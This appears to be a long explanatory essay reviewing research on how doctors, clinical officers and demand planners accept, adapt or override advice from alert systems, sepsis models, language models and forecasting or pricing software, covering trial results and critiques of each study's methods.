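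Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some failed to notice alerts at all. Others recognised them by a keyword or colour and cancelled them without reading the rest, which one doctor compared to "whack-a-mole". Some became more careful after making a mistake, then drifted back into the habit. But some doctors said that an alert they closed at once had still prompted them to consider the risk.

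Doctors also override alerts when they want to postpone acting on them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts, and their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is a reasonable response to one high reading.

A patient's history also seems to matter a great deal. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before. The paper's totals imply that they overrode only 4% of the rest (37 of 949). The doctors evidently distinguished between patients, although a drug that a patient has tolerated before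 can still be unsafe.

### The case of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its organs. Doctors can easily miss it early on. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

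*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, much worse than Epic had reported. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors could have been right to dismiss 88% of the flags.

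Doctors often learned nothing new even from a correct flag. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays the model flagged, about one in 38, were sepsis cases in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms for doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It would, but it would also miss more cases. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of this version.

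Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. For each system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
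|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but 74–87% of the patients it flags still don't develop sepsis. Only about one in every 21 to 35 scores above the threshold came in the 12 hours before sepsis began, so a doctor who sees no sign of sepsis may be right at the time, even if the patient develops it days later.

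The study's reference standard may also make doctors' dismissals look more accurate than they were. Patients counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics for them. If a doctor wrongly dismissed an alert and never treated the patient, the study would count the alert as a false alarm. The opposite error is also possible, since an alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics for a patient without sepsis, and the study would then count the alert as correct.

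A rival system, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), makes it easier to tell whether doctors considered an alert, because it asks them to evaluate each one and confirm or dismiss it. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, analysed two years of its use at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those, so a low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors are ignoring the alerts.

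Among patients with sepsis, doctors ordered the first antibiotic 1.85 hours sooner when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it, confirmed it later or never addressed it. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors probably confirm alerts fastest when the sepsis is obvious, and they would have treated many of those patients quickly anyway.

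### Can software learn from being overridden?

If doctors often override alerts for good reasons, their overrides could show developers what the software is missing. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI that recommends treatments for chronic disease. A doctor who rejects one treatment and chooses another shows which of the two an expert prefers for that patient. Developers already train language models on such comparisons, and in medicine they can also see what happened to the patient afterwards.

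Singh and colleagues divide overrides into five types, because each should teach the software something different:

| Type | Why the doctor overrides | What the software should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something the record lacks, such as that the patient isn't taking their pills | To take in more information about the patient |
| Judgement | Has the same facts but disagrees | To change its recommendation |
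| Workflow | Agrees but has no time today | Nothing |
| Protocol | Must follow a clinic rule | The clinic's rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | To keep recommending it and offer help |

Adapting a recommendation is considered the most informative response, because the change shows in which direction the advice was off. In an experiment, intensive-care clinicians adapted AI advice on treating sepsis.

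Software that learns from overrides may learn from doctors' mistakes. In the paper's example, the software correctly recommends a heart-failure drug, but 35 of 50 primary care doctors refer the patient to a specialist because they have never started anyone on the drug. Software that counted every response equally would stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues propose giving more weight to more capable doctors. For the other 15 doctors to outweigh the 35, each of their responses would have to count more than 2.3 times as much as an override (35 ÷ 15).

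The software would then have to work out which doctors are capable. In Singh and colleagues' design, it does this partly by checking how well its current model predicts each doctor's choices. This is circular, because a doctor who rightly disagrees with a bad recommendation can look incompetent. They recognise the problem and would check the result against what happened to patients, but they note that it is hard to tell whether an override caused a bad outcome or the patient was sicker to begin with. They work for Altitude, a company that uses such recommendations in practice, and the paper reports no test of the method.

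The studies of drug alerts suggest that the danger is real. Software that learned from the outpatient kidney overrides would learn from decisions that reviewers judged wrong about 70% of the time. The reasons doctors record for overrides may not reliably separate good ones from bad ones, either. One of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed had never been taught how to respond to alerts and just chose an answer that seemed to make sense.

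Such a mistake could also become permanent. Once the software stops making a recommendation, doctors can no longer accept it, and the override rate falls as if the software had improved. Singh and colleagues therefore want developers to track the recommendations their software drops, compare them with medical guidelines, and occasionally bring some back to check whether dropping them was right.

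## How do doctors use advice from language models?

A language model can comment on a whole case, whereas a drug alert covers one order and a sepsis score covers one risk. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial, run in late 2023, of whether using GPT-4 makes doctors better at diagnosis. GPT-4 is now several generations old.

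Fifty American doctors, about half of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers. All the doctors could use their usual references, such as Google, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored each part without knowing which group the doctor was in.

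Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, and the true effect could plausibly be from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 answering the cases by itself, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, had a median score of 92%.

GPT-4's 92% comes from only three runs through the same six cases. Its adjusted lead over doctors working without it was 16 points, but could be as small as 2 or as large as 30. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because a rubric that gives points for each finding rewards fuller answers. Still, GPT-4 seems to have been better at the task than the doctors, and they gained almost nothing from using it.

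The trial doesn't show why. All the doctors whose transcripts survived did consult GPT-4. Goh and colleagues suspect that the doctors prompted it badly, and 29 of the 50 used it less than once a month, if at all. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions two other possible reasons, that doctors stuck to the first diagnosis they thought of or that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The doctors did not record an answer before consulting the model, so nobody can work out how much correct advice they rejected.

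### Other tasks, better tools and training

GPT-4 helped more when doctors had to decide how to manage patients. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 American doctors did this for five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to the 2026 review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The extra time may account for some of the gain.

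Designing the tool for collaboration also seems to help. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians worked with a version of GPT-4 that had built-in instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis. Clinicians with only their usual resources scored 75%. Those who consulted the AI at the start scored 85%, those who consulted it after working on the case scored 82%, and the AI alone scored 90%. Using the tool therefore closed roughly half to two-thirds of the gap between the clinicians and the AI.

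The largest gain came from a trial in Pakistan, described in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All the doctors first took 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. The Lahore University of Management Sciences reports that, among the 58 participants, those using GPT-4o averaged 71% and those using ordinary online resources averaged 43%. Because both groups had the training, the trial shows how much GPT-4o helped trained doctors but doesn't measure the effect of the training itself.

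Less experienced doctors may benefit most from a model's advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), 28 doctors diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, then tried again with a model's suggestions. Blood specialists did better than the others at first, but afterwards there was no significant difference between levels of experience. With only seven doctors at each level, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Some of the improvement may also have come from trying a second time.

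Few of these results show doctors and AI together doing better than either alone. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Most of the advice in these trials was good. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the Pakistani trial, then tested what happens when some of it is bad, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They recruited 44 doctors who had completed the same kind of 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

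Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendation for each case, and could also use ordinary references. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice. The AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) describes the scoring, which closely followed Goh and colleagues' rubric.

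| | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The adjusted difference in the reasoning score was 14 points. This probably understates the effect of a planted error, because three of the six cases had none. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the doctors who got flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where it contained an error, nearly 29 points below the other group.

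The comparison group, however, had ChatGPT's genuine advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. In the team's earlier trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 28 points. On the same assumption as before, the reasoning score in the three flawed cases was about 23 points lower than with good advice. So the doctors may have done no worse with flawed advice than they would have done with none. This comparison is rough because the two trials differed in other ways, but the later trial can't rule out that possibility. It also can't measure over-reliance in the strict sense, because the doctors gave no answer before seeing the advice.

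Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a published reply. They argue that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so the result doesn't necessarily show special deference to machines. A mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might mislead a doctor just as much.

This is a fair criticism of the paper's claim about automation bias, because the trial had only one source of advice. The reason doctors make these errors affects what might prevent them. If they trust ChatGPT because it is a machine, teaching them about its weaknesses should help, but if they trust any plausible account of a case, they may need to get better at checking information in general. The doctors in this trial had 20 hours of AI training beforehand, which fits the second possibility slightly better, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

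An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving doctors the same advice under different labels, as Logg and colleagues did with volunteers. Each doctor would first write down an answer. Some would then get no advice, and the rest would get correct or wrong advice labeled as coming from either a language model or a senior colleague. If wrong advice reduced accuracy equally under both labels, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it reduced accuracy more under the AI label, doctors would be deferring to the AI because it is an AI. The experiment would need correct advice too, because doctors who simply give AI more weight would also accept more of its good suggestions.

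The advice would need identical wording under each label, because ChatGPT's advice is usually longer and the length itself might persuade doctors. The study would also need to be much larger. Qazi and colleagues planned for 25 doctors in each group to detect an 8-point difference, and detecting a 4-point difference between labels would take about four times as many per group. Qazi's group has since described a trial of possible remedies in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

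### Coloured warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice instead of a medical degree. Since 2024, a tool called AI Consult has used a language model to check their notes during visits.

In the first version of the system, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and did so in about 60% of visits. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026). The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits.

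The reviewers also found harmful suggestions in 115 visits, and 67 of these suggestions (58%) appeared in the final notes, although clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of visits overall. This suggests that clinicians may not resist wrong advice well, unless many of the 67 matched what they already planned to do. However, in 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first notes had completely gone by the end.

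Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. The later reviewers judged 7.8% of suggestions harmful. At that rate, finding none in 100 cases would be very unlikely, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards.

In January 2025, Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. GPT-4o checks the record whenever the clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician may open. A red warning pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can keep the original plan.

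Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians. For the rest, the software ran silently and recorded how many warnings they would have received. The main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning at least one of the final checks was still red.

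At first, this share was about the same for both groups, so clinicians were mostly not acting on the warnings. Penda reviewed the warnings, judged them generally good and began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues explained the tool and gave weekly feedback, and managers told clinicians how their left-in-red rate ranked against their peers'.

| | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
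| Visits left in red, with the tool | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, warnings hidden | 35–40% at the start | 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% | 13% |

The error reductions are relative to clinicians without the tool, and in the first month they could have been due to chance. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% without it. Coaching did not reach everyone, and by the end the best tenth of clinicians left almost no visits in red, while the worst tenth were getting worse again.

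Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because during the first month Penda also fixed software problems that had made responses too slow and red warnings hard to see reliably. Pressure to avoid red warnings could also have led some clinicians to write whatever cleared them, without changing the patient's care.

The error figures come from 108 physicians who graded the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Those figures work out to treatment errors in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it. But the graders saw only notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. The graders also often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared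 with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Acting on the warnings would probably have helped in many of the visits where the treatment check stayed red. Graders found treatment errors in 68% of those visits, compared with 54% where the check stayed yellow and 34% where it was green. A red warning was therefore informative, but graders found no treatment error in about a third of the visits that stayed red, and a green result did not rule out an error.

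### Did patients do better?

A later trial of nearly the same tool measured what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

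Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, and its results fit anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Another panel again judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group. Plans that a panel judges better may still make little difference within two weeks, especially as treatment failed for only about one patient in 50.

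The trial also gives an unusually direct view of what clinicians did with the advice. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases with a red warning:

| | Share of red warnings |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
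| Panel considered the clinician's choice justified | 28.4% |

Most clinicians adapted the advice, so counting only acceptances and overrides would miss the most common response. But they seem to have adapted it badly. The panel thought only 284 of the 1,000 choices were justified. Even if all 284 were among the 805 cases in which the clinician followed the advice partly or not at all, about 65% of the choices in those cases were unjustified.

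The panel rejected so little of the advice that false alarms can't explain why clinicians ignored it, as they can for sepsis alerts. But appropriate advice isn't always important, and a busy clinician may reasonably skip a correct warning that asks for a more detailed history. The panel also had to read the AI's advice to judge whether clinicians should have followed it, which may have made the clinicians' choices look worse. The trial added no incentives to follow the warnings, so it shows what clinicians do with the tool in ordinary use.

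### Do doctors filter what they adopt?

Newer models give doctors longer and more complete plans, so doctors often have to decide which parts to keep. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., November 2026) reports a small Google study of this. Nine primary care physicians divided up 200 written cases. For each case, one physician wrote a plan alone, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan.

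The share of plans that agreed with a standard medical reference rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The gain was largest in specialist cases, from 30% to 60%, compared with 61% to 74% in ordinary clinic cases. Physicians left their plans unchanged in 22% of clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the AI most where they knew least. That is plausible, but the clinic plans were also better to begin with, so physicians had less to add.

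Revisions made a plan worse in only six of 200 cases (3%). In one case, a physician rejected the AI's suggestion to start thyroid medication before a confirming test, but adopted other parts of its plan.

The measured gain may overstate the AI's benefit. No group of physicians revised their plans without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Another Gemini model graded the plans, and the scoring penalised omissions more heavily than unnecessary tests, which favours physicians who copy items from a long AI list. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite other research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating doctors, at a higher projected cost.

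The study also doesn't show how well the physicians resisted wrong advice. Only 3% of plans got worse, which could mean that the physicians were good at rejecting bad advice or that the AI rarely gave any.

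## Do planners improve a computer's sales forecast by changing it?

A company that sells thousands of products has to forecast sales of each one for the coming weeks or months. Software usually makes the first forecast by extrapolating past sales. One common method, exponential smoothing, takes a weighted average of past sales that gives recent ones more weight. These forecasts don't account for next month's promotion or a competitor's price cut, so planners review them, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production, and change the ones that look wrong.

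Actual sales soon become known, so a company can check whether each edit made the forecast more accurate, as long as it keeps the software's forecast, the edited version and the sales figures.

### Scoring an edit

The usual measure is the absolute percentage error, which is the gap between the forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales. An edit helped if the error is smaller after it than before. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give an example in which the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580. The edit raised the error from 3.4% to 12.1%. The same edit would have done better or worse with other sales figures:

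| Units sold | Error of the software's 600 | Error of the planner's 650 | The planner's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 3.4% | 12.1% | Wrong direction |
| 610 | 1.6% | 6.6% | Right direction, much too large |
| 640 | 6.3% | 1.6% | Right direction, slightly too large |
| 700 | 14.3% | 7.1% | Right direction, too small |

The edit helps whenever sales exceed 625, halfway between the two forecasts. A planner who changes a forecast in the right direction can therefore overshoot and still improve it, as long as the change is less than twice what was needed.

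A few very large errors strongly affect the average over many forecasts. Percentage errors also penalize high forecasts more than low ones, because a forecast can be too high by any percentage but too low by at most 100%. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, argue that many common error measures are unsuited to judging planners' edits. It is safer to look at the median error and the direction of the edit as well as the average.

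### What happened at four companies

The best-known study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer, all based in Britain. Planners' edits improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large edits tended to help more, small ones often made forecasts worse, and upward edits were much less likely to help than downward ones.

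An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the details. Planners changed between 61% and 92% of the manufacturers' monthly forecasts, but only 8% to 14% of the retailer's weekly ones. The retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they had little time for most of them. Most of the 66,068 forecasts in the data were therefore ones that nobody touched, and the results rest on about 12,900 edits:

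| Edits | Number | Average error, before → after | Median error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Downward edits clearly helped. The manufacturers' upward edits are harder to judge, because they raised the average error but lowered the median error. A minority of them were probably far too high, and percentage errors magnify such mistakes. Overall, the manufacturers' edits reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points.

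Fildes and Goodwin say that if the manufacturers had banned upward edits, the remaining edits would have cut the average error by over 20 points. That average covers only the downward edits. Spread over every forecast that planners had changed, the gain would be about 9 points, still far better than 3.6. But a ban would stop planners from raising a forecast before a big promotion, and Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend one.

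When the retailer's forecasters raised the software's number, they were often estimating how much stock to hold so that the shops would rarely run out, and they called that estimate a forecast. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 as a safe level of stock. These edits look very poor when scored as predictions of sales. That scoring is unfair to the forecasters, although the company was also at fault for using "forecast" to mean both expected sales and a safe level of stock.

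The retailer's software was also poor. Assuming that each product would sell as much as it had the week before gave more accurate forecasts than either the software or the planners. The planners' downward edits may have helped partly because the software was weak, and they would help less if the company bought a better program.

### Large changes and small ones

Any edit in the wrong direction makes the forecast worse. Fildes and colleagues divided the edits at the median size for each company and direction, and counted how often planners had moved the forecast the right way. These are the shares that went the wrong way:

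| | Smaller edits | Larger edits |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 45% | 26% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 37% | 21% |
| Retailer, upward | 64% | 39% |
| Retailer, downward | 23% | 18% |

The manufacturers' smaller upward edits were hardly better than random guessing, which would give about 50%. This comparison doesn't depend on percentage errors, so it is good evidence that upward edits really were worse than downward ones.

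Fildes and Goodwin think that large edits do better because planners need a good reason, such as a confirmed promotion, to risk making them. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to explain it if the sales don't come, so someone who has heard only a vague rumour changes the number a little. This is plausible, but the companies kept such poor records of why planners made each change that the researchers had to use the size of an edit as a stand-in for the quality of the information behind it.

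Planners tended to overshoot more as their upward edits got larger. When the manufacturers' planners were right to raise a forecast, they raised it too far almost half the time. They seem to have been better at spotting that something would increase sales than at estimating by how much.

Bad timing does not seem to explain the wrong-way edits. If a planner expected a promotion to lift sales in March but the increase came in April, the planner's edit the following month should usually be right. At the manufacturers, 33% of the edits that followed a wrong-way edit also went the wrong way, about the same as the overall rate of 32%.

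### Later evidence and newer software

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' edits typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward edits were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward edits usually improved it, especially when they were large. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked.

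Results varied widely between companies. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites an earlier version of the pooled study and reports that improvements in accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets, presumably meaning the share of products whose forecasts improved. The average of "just over half" is therefore a poor guide to any particular company, which would have to check whether its own planners' changes made its forecasts more accurate.

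Most of this evidence concerns simple statistical software. Machine-learning systems can use prices, holidays and promotions as well as past sales, which leaves planners with less to add. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a field experiment with machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. In the experiment, human intervention helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and was least likely to help with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty.

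Planners may help less when sales are hard to predict because the figures are full of random swings, and planners who react to them add errors of their own. For a forecast months ahead, though, a planner may know of a change in the company's plans that hasn't yet affected sales. This is only one possible explanation, and planners' knowledge might matter less if the company fed its plans into the system.

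Language models have begun to take over the editing of forecasts. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises a statistical forecast through a limited set of actions and must support each one with evidence. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), language models improved on conventional stock-ordering formulas by detecting shifts in demand, seasonal patterns and interruptions in supply. People who could guide the model improved the results further, for instance by pointing out a recent jump in demand or ordering fewer blazers in summer.

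The researchers concluded that people and language models added value through the same kind of reasoning. If so, the planner's advantage in these tasks comes from catching things the model missed, and a better model would miss fewer of them. Planners would keep an advantage where they have information the model lacks.

### Why planners change forecasts that don't need it

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the bad upward edits mainly to optimism. A planner who estimates the effect of a promotion hears about it from the colleagues who designed it. Psychologists have found similar optimism about construction projects, which usually cost more and take longer than planned.

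However, some of what looks like optimism may be fear of running out of stock. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of forecasters considered it more costly to forecast too little than too much. In their experiment, 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, predicted sales after learning how often the company wanted to have the product in stock. They tended to forecast too much when that target was high, particularly during promotions. The same tendency appeared in earlier experiments, even when researchers told forecasters to give the most likely figure and paid them for accuracy. A planner with this habit would look much like an optimist in company data, so the data can't be used to tell them apart.

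A large error in the previous forecast can also prompt planners to change the next one, according to the talk *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024). If sales swung for no lasting reason, the software's next forecast may be fine, and changing it does harm. People are good at inventing reasons for random swings. In one meeting that Fildes and Goodwin describe, managers said sales had risen because customers had stocked up before a price increase, then explained why customers had not done so the year before.

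Reacting to recent sales sometimes helps, though. In the four companies, the edits that helped most moved the forecast in the same direction as the latest change in sales. They cut the median error by about 6 percentage points after a rise and 12 after a fall, probably because the software was too slow to respond to shifts in demand. But planners can rarely tell from a single month's sales whether demand has shifted or the change is random.

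Office politics can push forecasts up or down. Fildes and Goodwin's *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* describes operations departments that inflate forecasts to avoid running out of stock, and forecasts set low so that sales staff earn rewards for beating them. In an older survey of product managers at a multinational, 92% thought that politics influenced their forecasts. Politically motivated edits may benefit the person making them even though the forecast becomes less accurate.

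Some planners seem to make changes just to show that they are doing their job. About a third of the edits at the four companies changed the forecast by less than 10%, and Fildes and Goodwin compare the tiniest ones to leaving a calling card. A consultant told them that people in review meetings tend to change more of the early forecasts than the later ones, as they get tired. That is only an anecdote, but a company could easily check it.

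Planners eventually see the actual sales, but they evidently learn little from them if they don't check whether their edits helped. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, only 44% of forecasters said they reviewed whether their edits had improved accuracy. The drug company in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* kept overriding its software for many years. This took managers considerable effort and often made the forecasts worse, yet they believed they were making extensive use of the system.

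### What overrides do to profit

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Some retailers use software to choose prices or orders directly, which makes it possible to measure how overrides affect profit.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment at a company that sells replacement car parts. Merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing but lowered them for mature and declining products. A likely reason is that new products have little sales history for the software to learn from, so a merchant's knowledge of the market may help. That knowledge probably adds less once the sales history contains most of the relevant information.

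Zalando, a large European fashion retailer, ran two bigger experiments. An algorithm sets the price of most of its products in each country (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). Category managers, who specialise in one kind of clothing, can then lower the price, but they must apply the same discount in every country.

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. It included only the half of the managers' overrides that looked worst beforehand, based on the profit margins Zalando expected from the managers' prices and the algorithm's. Zalando then blocked the overrides for a randomly chosen group of products for 15 days, without telling the managers. These products had 30% higher prices, 65% lower sales and 237% higher profits than the products whose overrides went ahead. The profit difference is so large partly because the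 managers' prices left little profit to begin with, and one half of the products with those prices was losing money on average.

The second experiment blocked all overrides for a random group drawn from 650,000 products in eight countries. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, blocking reduced revenue by 38%, and its effect on profit was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But these averages again combined good and bad overrides. Blocking the overrides that Zalando had ranked in the better half reduced profits. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase profits, though this time the increase could have been due to chance.

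So the managers did have useful knowledge, and a simple prediction could sort many of their good overrides from their bad ones before anyone saw the results. But the experiments lasted only about two weeks. Managers often cut prices to clear stock that isn't selling, and a fashion company that blocks those cuts may have to sell the leftovers even more cheaply at the end of the season. Three of the four researchers also work for Zalando.

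Managers may override recommendations in the wrong cases. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) studied store managers who received automatic recommendations on when and how much to order. They departed from the recommendations most when the algorithm was most accurate, and were more likely to follow them when it was least accurate and their own judgement would have been most valuable. The researchers suggest that managers trust themselves on easy products and turn to the algorithm for hard ones. This partly conflicts with Revilla and colleagues' finding that people add least when uncertainty is high, although that study looked at forecasts and this one at stock levels.

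An override can also be sensible because the software is designed for the wrong goal. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 combinations of product and store at a supermarket chain and found that managers consistently changed the automatic orders. They note that managers may depart from the system's advice when their own incentives differ from its aim of minimising costs. For example, a program that counts only the cost of stock doesn't account for the benefit of spreading deliveries so that staff can unpack them on quiet days.

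### Should companies forbid small changes?

If small edits are mostly useless, a company could forbid them and still let planners make the large edits that tend to help. The benefit to accuracy would be modest, because a small edit can't do much damage. The time saved could matter more. The drug company in the 2007 study held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

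Forbidding small edits is nearly the opposite of the laboratory remedy, which let volunteers make only small edits. That remedy, though, suits people who know nothing the model doesn't.

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* tested the idea of blocking small changes, but with orders instead of forecasts. It covers packaged meat and ready meals at an upmarket European chain, where staff could reduce the order quantity that the software proposed. Reducing an order avoids waste but can leave the shelf empty.

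Staff were more likely to cut an order if the product had recently run out, even though an empty shelf suggests that the shop should order more. The researchers attribute this to staff mistaking sales for demand. If a shop sells all ten of its lasagnes by noon, the records show sales of ten, even if customers would have bought twenty. The software allows for the missing sales and proposes a larger order, which looks excessive to staff.

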